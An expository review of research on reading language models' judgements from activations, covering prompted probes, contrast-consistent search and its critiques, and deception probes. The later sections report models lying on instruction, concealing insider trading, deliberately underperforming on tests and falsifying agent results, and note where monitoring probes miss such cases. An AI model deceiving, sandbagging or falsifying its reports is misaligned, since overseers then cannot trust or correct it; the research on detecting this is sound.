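# Reading a language model's judgements from the activation changes an instruction causes

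## Activations, verdicts and the three kinds of label

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In doing so, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. Some researchers use these recordings to study how a model assesses an input. For example, a researcher might run the model once on the input "camel" alone and once on the instruction "Is it found in the desert?" followed by "camel", recording the activation at the same place in both runs. The difference between the two activations is the activation shift. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) use this example in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, where they pair the desert question with 80 objects and a question about malicious content with about 1,800 prompts. They claim that activations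 recorded with the instruction predict the model's own assessment of each input better than activations recorded from the input alone.

A model's activations can be informative even when its answer is not, so asking the model, though simpler, is not always enough. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a simple classifier on the activations of one middle layer, tested on logical structures absent from its training, ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in about 96% of pairs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap in eight models, on 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense (such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents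 lung cancer). A linear function of the activation recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time.

### From a prompt to a yes or a no

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a layer adds something to each vector and does not replace it, so that every token carries a running total from the bottom of the stack to the top. The name for this running total is the residual stream. In symbols, with h for the vector and ℓ for the layer,

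h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ.

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term works on one token's vector by itself. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with the common Llama design that has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. In that model, a 20-token prompt yields 640 layer outputs (own calculation), so an experimenter has to choose which layer and token to read, and this choice is called the reading point.

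*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that attention lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The last token's vector is therefore the only one that can depend on the whole prompt. This also makes the order of instruction and input matter. If the question comes before "camel", the model uses it when computing the vectors for "camel". If the question comes afterwards, only the vectors of tokens after "camel" can combine information from both.

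LeVi and colleagues read the activations at the last token, after the final layer. In a chat model, the software wraps the user's text in a template, so the last token is part of the marker that opens the model's reply, not "camel". *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, mainly used the last token of the user's message. Which token gave higher accuracy depended on the dataset. On a collection of harmful requests, the template's last token gave 65% accuracy and the user's last token 43%, whereas on a collection of emails with planted instructions the figures were 29% and 71%.

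The model's answer comes from the same place. It rescales the final vector at the last token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the whole step in one line, with LN for the rescaling and W_U for the matrix:

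p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)).

For a yes-or-no question, only the "yes" and "no" rows of the table matter. Villuri and colleagues subtract the "no" row from the "yes" row, call the result u, and define the margin m = u · h, where h is the rescaled final vector. "Yes" is more probable than "no" exactly when m is above zero.

The verdict, the answer the model gives when asked, is therefore the sign of one weighted sum over the final activation. The prefixed activation A(Q‖p), read at the last token of the final layer, is the vector from which the model computes its verdict on that prompt. In Llama-style models, some direction in this activation space must separate the yes verdicts from the no verdicts, though a classifier may not find it from a few dozen examples. The raw activations A(p) need not have such a direction, because there the model is only preparing a reply to a bare word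 such as "camel".

The margin also explains what went wrong with the model that always answered "yes". Its margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in about 89% of pairs, but the whole distribution lay far on the "yes" side of zero. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The classifier on the activations improved on the margin by 0.076 in this model and by only 0.008 in a larger one of the same family, so the activations added rather little to what the margin already showed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result. On three ordinary question sets, the probability a model gave to an answer being true was about as good a guide as its activations, and a large gap appeared only on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions.

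A fair test of any reading of activations therefore compares it with the margin, not just the spoken answer. Some failures, though, are not explained by a badly placed threshold. When Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, although the activations separated them well. Moving a threshold can't fix that because it doesn't change the ranking.

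### Probes and how to score them

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. One way to get the weights is logistic regression, which adjusts them until the sums fit a set of labelled examples; LeVi and colleagues and Fomin both do this. The class-mean direction is cruder. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones,

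w = μ₊ − μ₋,

and the score of a new activation a is w · a. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, prefer it because tuned probes did worse when the required form of the answer changed.

A probe on the raw activations needs labelled examples but almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, compare this with asking the model directly, which needs no labels but more computation. Putting an instruction before the input and then probing needs both the labels and the extra computation, so it is worth doing only if it reads the judgement better.

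The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In an invented example, the positives camel and cactus score 5 and 2, while the negatives piano, pizza and shoe score 3, 1 and 0. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, all except cactus and piano, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 2.5, the probe gets cactus and piano wrong and the other three objects right, which is no better than answering "no" every time. At 1.5, it gets four right.

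When one class is much more common than the other, the accuracy of always guessing that class is hard to beat. Qwen-2.5-32B, one of the models that LeVi and colleagues tested, gave the verdict "malicious" on only 15 of 1,800 prompts. A probe on its raw activations predicted the verdicts with 99.1% accuracy but found none of the 15. Always predicting "not malicious" would have scored 99.2% (own calculation).

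A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 80 examples perfectly without learning anything useful, so researchers score it only on examples it has not seen. With the 80 objects, LeVi and colleagues train on 79, score the one left out, and repeat this for every object. Leaving out one example at a time is too lenient for prompts collected from many sources, because some source datasets contain only malicious prompts and others, such as a collection of Enron's office emails, contain only harmless ones. A probe can then score very well by recognising the source.

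Fomin measured how much this inflates a probe's score. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same 18 datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin withheld each dataset in turn from training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the raw activation with 89% accuracy, which suggests that a probe could use dataset identity as a shortcut.

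### Dataset label, self-label and judgement

All of these measures presuppose labels, and the choice of label settles what a good score means. A dataset label comes from people or from an answer key. In the object experiment it comes from the list that LeVi and colleagues drew up, with 20 desert objects, 20 ocean objects and 40 neutral ones. A self-label comes from the model's own verdict. They set it to 1 when the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" after the instruction and the input, and to 0 otherwise:

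y(p) = 1 if Pr(yes | Q‖p) > Pr(no | Q‖p), else 0.

A model's answers need not match the list. Of the 80 objects, the list counts 20 as desert objects, while Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to the desert question for 25 and Qwen-2.5-32B for 15. So Llama accepted at least five objects that the list does not count as desert objects, and Qwen rejected at least five that it does (own calculation). Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes. For example, the list labels "butterfly" neutral, but some butterflies live in deserts.

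Then there is the judgement. Jang and colleagues use the word for the model's internal assessment, which the verdict is supposed to express, and they point out that a wrong verdict alone cannot show which of the two failed. The model may have assessed the input wrongly, or it may have assessed it correctly and then failed to put the assessment into the required form. (Their method for telling these apart relies on an expression subspace, the few directions along which activations change when only the form or meaning of the answer changes.)

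Researchers do not observe a model's judgement directly. They infer it from activations, usually with a probe, which they train on dataset labels or self-labels because no third kind of label is available. Even a probe with a high AUROC can pick up information that the model never uses in answering. Intervention offers somewhat better evidence. When Jang and colleagues pushed activations along their class-mean direction, the models' scores moved towards the corresponding answer in all 14 combinations of model and dataset under the yes-or-no format. The direction is therefore involved in how the model reaches its verdict, but this does not prove that the direction is the judgement.

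All three labels could differ for the same word. In an invented example, someone asks a model whether a dune belongs to the desert, the ocean or neither. The dataset label is "desert", because the list has "dune" under desert. The judgement might be "ocean", because so many texts about dunes are about coasts that the balance of evidence inside the model favours the ocean. The self-label might still be "neither", because the model tends to choose the last option on offer.

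Each label is either "yes" or "no", so at least two of the three must agree. When the dataset label and the self-label disagree, the judgement can match only one of them, which makes these cases so useful. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14. The answer key marks this wrong because the product is 196, but when asked whether its answer is correct, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.86. If a probe gives this answer a high score, the score matches the model's opinion of the answer rather than its actual correctness.

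### What the experiments compare

One of the three questions in the experiments with instructions is whether the instruction makes the judgement easier to read. A researcher can test this by training one probe on A(p) and another on A(Q‖p), with the same inputs, labels and held-out tests, and comparing their performance. There is some reason to expect a gain, because Jang and colleagues found that the AUROC for whether a proposed answer was correct rose from 0.741 just before their question to 0.812 just after it, though they put the question after the material rather than before it.

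Training the probe on A(Q‖p) − A(p) instead of A(Q‖p) could help or hurt. Both vectors contain a lot of information about the input that is unrelated to deserts, and subtracting the raw activation A(p) cancels whatever they share. But subtraction also adds noise, because the raw activation contains things the prefixed activation lacks, such as preparations for a chatty reply to the bare word "camel". Which effect is larger has to be tested, and may well differ between models.

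A probe may track whether an answer is correct or whether the model thinks it is correct. The dataset label and the self-label agree on most inputs, so a probe trained on either will look like a good probe for the other. Only inputs where the labels conflict can distinguish the two. On those inputs, a probe for correctness and a probe for the model's own opinion should rank the same answers in opposite orders.

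## Reading truth from pairs of contrasting prompts

Researchers were comparing pairs of activations to find out what a model takes to be true several years before LeVi and colleagues put the desert question to their models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to answer yes-or-no questions from activations without any labels. They argue that a model trained to imitate people picks up their mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may pick up errors the raters miss. Dataset labels can contain the same mistakes, and a self-label only repeats the model's own answer. Burns and colleagues therefore relied on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They hoped that few features of a model other than truth would follow this rule.

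### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model reads both, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). One of the texts is true and the other false, but they also end in different words, and that difference is large and of no interest. To remove it, Burns and colleagues average all the "Yes" activations and subtract this average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" activations:

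φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Whatever the word "Yes" adds to every text equally disappears, and only what varies from question to question remains. (Subtracting the mean shift from an activation shift works in the same way.)

A linear probe then turns each of these activations into a number between 0 and 1, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ squeezes any number into that range. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two losses small:

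L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to one. A useless probe that always gives 0.5 also meets this condition, so it is penalised by the confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the numbers is close to zero. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that gives 0.5 to both has a total loss of 0.25 (own calculation). Training averages the total loss over all the questions and never uses an answer key.

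For a new question, the probe's score is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The losses do not determine whether a high score means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better accuracy, which cannot fall below 50%.

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to everyday physics, with about nine phrasings of each task. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets.

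| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| The model's answer, threshold adjusted | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Main direction of variation in the pairs | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with dataset labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS was four points better than the model's adjusted answers and less sensitive to phrasing. The adjustment moves the threshold until half the answers are "yes", much like the repair Villuri and colleagues made to the margin. It alone accounts for about half of the gap between the raw answers and CCS (own calculation). The labelled probe was 12.5 points better than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not find.

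The third row of the table casts doubt on the theory behind the method. To get it, Burns and colleagues took the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), found the direction along which they vary most (the top principal component) and split them at zero. This uses neither loss, yet it scores within about one point of CCS. Most of the method's accuracy seems to come from pairing the texts and subtracting the averages, and very little from the logical rule.

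A test with misleading prompts looked more promising. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt, hoping that the model would imitate the wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the adjusted accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This gap may not mean that the model represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, because correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect. The prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unlike the text the model was trained on. CCS also kept its accuracy only on activations from the encoder, the half of UnifiedQA that processes the prompt. On activations from the half that generates the answer, it dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%.

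### An opinion in place of the truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many properties other than truth also satisfy the two losses. For any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter k, a probe can have p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two numbers always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both losses are zero, the lowest possible value. The losses only compare the two texts of the same question, so they can't favour a probe that picks out questions whose answer is "yes" over one that picks out questions containing a k.

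Their second theorem starts from a probe that CCS has already found. If we replace p with 1 − p for both texts of any chosen questions, the consistency loss stays the same, because the sum of the two numbers stays equally far from one. For example, a sum of 1.1 becomes 0.9. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats numbers near one like numbers near zero. Farquhar and colleagues use this corrected form throughout. We can therefore produce any set of answers without changing the loss by choosing which questions to flip.

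Farquhar and colleagues point out that such probes exist in theory, but a linear probe may be unable to express them and training may never find them. In practice, the result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that CCS first removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the final word, and then assumes that the next most prominent is knowledge.

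Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption by adding distractions. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by a sentence that called the review either positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two other label-free methods classified the reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The two other methods now sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

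A more realistic version replaced the stray word with a character's opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, at random, that she thought this one was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but no longer predicted the review's sentiment well. Logistic regression trained on the dataset labels still did, so the activations still contained the review's sentiment, but Alice's opinion had become more prominent.

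The experiment with Alice is slightly weaker evidence against the methods than it looks, for two reasons, though neither applies to the result with bananas and sheds. First, the prompt also stated that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, and it ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". A speaker who always copies Alice would be telling the truth by repeating her view, so the methods may have found a kind of truth after all. Second, it is uncertain whether the probe follows her opinion. A record of what Alice thinks would be the same in both texts of a pair, but the consistency loss is low only for a number that switches between them. The probe could instead be tracking whether the last word matches Alice's opinion, which does switch, and Farquhar and colleagues concede in a footnote that their results fit this explanation equally well.

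In a third version, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the worked examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training in following instructions, stating Alice's explicit opinion once was not enough to produce the effect, so Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it several times.

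Farquhar and colleagues also changed the instruction without adding any distraction. On TruthfulQA, the label-free methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for a literal reading and careful research. The researchers see this as a weakness of the methods, because there is no principled way to choose the prompt. The result could also mean that an instruction can make a judgement easier to read, although the differences were less consistent in the two other models.

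### The same statement under two instructions

A contrast pair can also keep the statement fixed and change the instruction before it. *Representation Engineering* (2023) proposes studying a model through whole patterns of activation rather than single neurons, and uses honesty as its main worked example. Later researchers trained deception probes on its pairs of instructions, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how their probe works and test it on a wider range of lies.

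The model receives one of two instructions: "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "a deceptive person". The researcher then inserts the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. A logistic regression probe is trained to identify which instruction the model received from the activations over the reply, excluding the last five tokens. Its input therefore covers "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. This prevents the probe from simply detecting falsehoods and is meant to leave only the intent to deceive.

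The label is therefore the instruction, not a dataset label for the statement or a self-label. It does not depend on what the model believes about whales, and the model does not choose what to write. A probe that detects an intent to mislead would get a perfect training score, but so would one that detects a role-play about a dishonest character or the word "deceptive" earlier in the prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a control in which the inserted replies made no claim that could be a lie. Probes could still tell the two instructions apart, so a high AUROC for the instruction does not prove that a probe detects lies.

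When the model writes its own answers, the instruction can stand in for lying only if the model obeys it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when each instruction appears equally often. With d for the rate at which the model lies under an instruction, it is

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

The result varies widely between models. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to assess simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", instructing them once to be truthful and once to answer incorrectly. The last column below applies the formula to their results and counts every wrong answer as a lie, although some were surely mistakes.

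| Model | Right when told to be truthful | Right when told to deceive | Instruction agrees with lying (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95% | 49% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% | 52% |

For Mistral-7B, the instruction is hardly a better guide to whether the answer was false than a coin toss. Long and colleagues write that all the models readily follow deceptive instructions, but that is a generous description of a model that still gives the right answer 92% of the time. (One sentence in their caption suggests that the deceptive figures measure agreement with the reversed answer. In that case Llama-3.1-8B would have disobeyed nine times out of ten, which does not fit the rest of the paper.)

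Probes trained on instruction pairs catch some lies. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached AUROCs above 0.96 on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. But Natarajan and colleagues' own probe, trained with the same pair of instructions on Gemma-2-9B, averaged only 0.689 over ten datasets. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. On known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, it got 0.374, so it usually gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie.

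To find out why, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the training facts 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0%. Each pair of instructions seems to pick out a particular kind of behaviour rather than deception in general, since the wording shouldn't matter this much if every probe detected the same thing. A probe probably works when the test contains the kind of behaviour its instructions pick out. For example, instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the MASK facts to 0.697.

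Choosing the best instructions separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, so the figure overstates the method's performance. The best single pair, chosen on other examples, averaged 0.721. Probes trained on labelled examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within a dataset, though clues specific to each dataset may account for part of that score, as they did in Fomin's experiments.

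The false alarms support the same conclusion. According to Natarajan and colleagues, follow-up studies found that instruction-pair probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, and one of these studies concluded that such classifiers mainly distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. The training data would lead one to expect this, because every "deceptive" example instructs the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The "honest" examples also instruct it to pretend, but stating facts as an honest person would is close to what a chat model does anyway.

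Even a small rate of false alarms is a problem for anyone who monitors a model, because most of its output is harmless. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of AI agents at work and reported an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified results. The probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The activations came from a second model that processed the records afterwards, so the probe could detect signs of falsification in the text but not the intentions of the agent that wrote it.

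### Whether an instruction alters the judgement

All these methods assume that the added words reveal the model's judgement without changing it. An instruction might add the same vector to every activation and leave the model's ranking of statements unchanged, which would be harmless. It might also change the truth direction, so that a probe trained without the instruction fails but one trained with it works. Or it might change the ranking itself, and then the researcher is reading a judgement that the instruction helped to create.

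Long and colleagues recorded activations in two of their models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, under three instructions. These asked for a truthful assessment, an incorrect one, or, in the neutral case, just an assessment. At every layer, they trained probes on the activation at the last token before the reply to predict the answer the instruction called for, then tested the probes on topics left out of training. Under all three instructions, probe accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the model keeps its knowledge of the facts and only reverses the answer late in the process.

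High probe accuracy under the deceptive instruction does not show whether the model keeps the truth intact until the end or reverses it early on. The answer the probe predicts is the exact opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts it well is also a good truth probe with its sign reversed. Training a probe under the truthful instruction and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one would distinguish the two cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting results for such a fixed direction alongside those for retrained probes before interpreting any difference as a change in the model.

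Long and colleagues also measured how far the activations moved, using sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. For each instruction, they averaged the features over a dataset and compared the averages. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close in every layer of Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (where 1 means the same direction). The truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16.

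This is reassuring for a question like "Is it found in the desert?", which resembles the neutral instruction much more than the deceptive one. But an average over a dataset doesn't show what happened to any single statement. If the deceptive instruction had added the same vector to every activation, the averages would have moved just as far apart, but the ranking of the statements would not have changed. All three conditions also contained an instruction, so none of them corresponds to the raw activation.

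Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, compared each statement with and without a premise in front of it. In a typical item, the question is whether New York has its shortest day in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the probe scores the proposed answer. They then replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters, neither of which should affect the answer.

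A logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on statements without premises, responded sensibly to relevant premises. Its average score for an answer was 0.50 without premises, 0.78 with premises that supported the answer and 0.24 with premises that contradicted it. But irrelevant text moved the score about as much as relevant premises did. The ratio was about 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters. These shifts had no consistent direction relative to the answer, so they resemble noise more than a mistaken belief. When training included the premises, the ratios fell to 0.58 and 0.52.

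They then pushed the activations of a premise along the truth direction in Llama-2-13B, and the score of the conclusion moved as expected, by at most about ten percentage points. So the model uses the direction, at least in part, when it infers what follows from a premise.

A question put before an input gives no information about camels, so it is not a premise. But if random characters can move a truth score this much, a difference between A(p) and A(Q‖p) could come from adding any text at all. An experiment on instructions therefore needs a control in which the added text is unrelated to the judgement. It also needs a probe trained on activations recorded with the instruction, since a probe trained on bare inputs may be inaccurate when the instruction is present.

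*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that matters here. The researchers trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements with an instruction to assess whether they are correct. They used four models and nine tasks, ranging from statements like "The city of Paris is in France" to sums with three operations. They then measured the angle between the probes' directions and each probe's AUROC on tasks it wasn't trained on. The instruction changed the truth directions significantly and could also make a probe transfer better to tasks that rely on recalling facts.

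The layer also matters a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when Poulis and colleagues tested it on statements containing "not", its AUROC between layers 4 and 10 was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. (Negated questions cause related difficulties.) In the later layers, the directions for simple facts also became more similar from one layer to the next, but this was less true of sums and counting. A judgement about deserts is probably closer to a simple fact, and LeVi and colleagues read it after the final layer, where these results give less reason to doubt the reading.

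A change in the truth direction does not prove that the judgement changed, because a probe's weights also depend on whatever else in the activations correlates with the label, and an instruction changes much of that. Together, the three studies make it unlikely that an instruction leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. When the instruction is a plain question, they give more reason to expect a clearer signal than a distorted one, but none of them compares verdicts that match the dataset labels to verdicts that don't, before and after the model is asked.

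### Label-free contrasts in 2026

Researchers still use contrast pairs, now also for preference judgements, but they make more modest claims for CCS. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) use CCS to check whether a model treats opposite statements consistently, and say they are not trying to improve probe performance.

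They start from pairs of a safe and a harmful statement. Some pairs express two different views on a topic, for example "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Others differ only by the word "not". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts, and a CCS probe, trained with the same two losses as in 2022, assigns a number to each. Sadiekh and colleagues then calculate a contradiction index,

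CI = p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no),

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In their example, a probe that gives 0.85 to the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.88 to the harmful one gets an index of 0.77. If the numbers are 0.92 and 0.14, the index is 0.20.

A second measure, polar consistency, compares agreeing with the safe statement to rejecting the harmful one:

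PC = ½ [(p(safe, yes) − p(harmful, no))² + (p(safe, no) − p(harmful, yes))²] · s.

Here s is +1 if the probe prefers the same statement whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", and −1 if the preference switches. A negative value thus indicates a contradiction, but a value near zero can mean either perfect consistency or a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The contradiction index distinguishes these two cases because it is 0 for a probe that is certain and consistent and 0.5 for one that always gives 0.5 (own calculation).

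Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They report that larger models separated safe from harmful statements more accurately and that models trained to follow instructions were more stable. They also added a control that CCS lacked. If "not" always marks the safe statement, a probe could tell the pair apart by that word alone, so they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that the probe depended on the meaning of "not" and not just on the presence of an extra token.

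The proof by Farquhar and colleagues still applies, because the losses are the same. Safe and harmful statements also differ in tone and in how often people write them, and a probe that tracked either difference could look entirely consistent. Sadiekh and colleagues train their probe without labels, but they need to know which statement is harmful to measure the separation, so the evidence for what the probe has found still depends on labels. For truth probes, *The Truth Was Never Gone* goes further and recommends training on labelled examples from both honest and deceptive contexts wherever these exist.

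## Asking the question before probing

A researcher who wants to know whether a passage contains violence can ask the model, train a probe on the raw activation, or ask the model and then probe the activation that produces its answer. Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI compared these methods on an earlier version of GPT-4o, and they call the third one prompted probing. They wanted a practical way to monitor text, so they used dataset labels throughout.

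### Asking, probing and doing both

| Task | Source of the labels | Test examples (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Experts | 149 / 373 |
| Violence | Experts | 222 / 300 |
| Correctness of GPT-4o's answers | A language model with the answer key | 1,013 / 1,017 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | The public Rotten Tomatoes dataset | 871 / 835 |

The harassment and violence tasks share a set of 2,610 passages. For the correctness task, GPT-4o answered factual questions from SimpleQA, which were chosen to be hard for it, and the researchers kept 10,000 question-answer pairs. They also used about 10,000 film reviews. For each task, they set aside a fifth of the examples for testing and trained probes on larger and larger portions of the rest.

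In most experiments the question came after the passage, so the activation was A(p‖Q) rather than A(Q‖p). The probe was a logistic regression on the last token, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model, where probes worked best. Tillman and Mossing scored the model's own answer by its margin, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain a low score.

The best method depended mostly on the number of labelled examples. Asking the model needs none and was hard to beat when there were few. Among the probes, the prompted one generally did best with few examples, and that was also when its lead over the raw probe was largest. With enough examples, even the raw probe could overtake asking. On SimpleQA, all the probes were much better than asking at detecting wrong answers.

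The main alternative to the prompted probe was a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder. It took each feature's highest value in the passage and kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes. With plenty of labels, it did about as well as the prompted probe without needing a question. On film reviews with few labels, it did worse than the probes on the last token, probably because the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment and the other tokens add noise.

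The prompted probe's advantage over asking seems to come largely from its labels. When Tillman and Mossing combined the probe's score with the margin, the result was hardly better than the better of the two alone. They also tried a method without labels, which takes the differences between the activations of many pairs of passages and finds their main direction of variation. It never beat asking, although it read the same activations as the prompted probe. A probe trained on the experts' labels can learn where the experts draw the line between violence and, say, a rough football match, while the question only names the category. It can therefore beat the verdict without reading a better judgement inside the model. (Putting up to 32 labelled examples into the prompt did not help the model draw the line, and on the moderation tasks it made the answers worse.)

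The large gap on SimpleQA has another possible explanation. GPT-4o answered each question five times, and the researchers kept only questions whose five answers were all right or all wrong. Every answer to a question therefore has the same label, so a probe could do well by recognising which questions are on obscure topics, without assessing the answer. No question appeared in both training and test data, so the probe could not have relied on memorised questions, but it could still have recognised obscure topics.

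The comparison with the raw probe is also imperfect. Many of the moderation passages are conversations. For the raw probe, the model received them in its usual chat format, with special markers for each speaker, but for the prompted probe the researchers rewrote them as plain text inside a single message. This change could explain some of the difference between the two probes' results, but not the gain on film reviews, which are single texts in both conditions.

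Prompted probes also generalized fairly well to unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between conversations and other passages. At equal scores on familiar data, the prompted probe matched or beat the raw probe on unfamiliar data in all four comparisons, while the autoencoder probe did worse than the raw probe in two.

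### Why a question can help

Without a question, the last token's activation mainly serves to predict how a reply to the passage would begin. The passage may be hundreds of tokens long, and the evidence of violence may lie in the activations of a few words in the middle. Suppose one of those words is "punches" and we add the question "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage. The next token should now be "Yes" or "No", and the right answer depends on "punches". Attention lets the question's tokens draw on that word's activation, and later layers can then pass the result to the last token, where the probe reads it.

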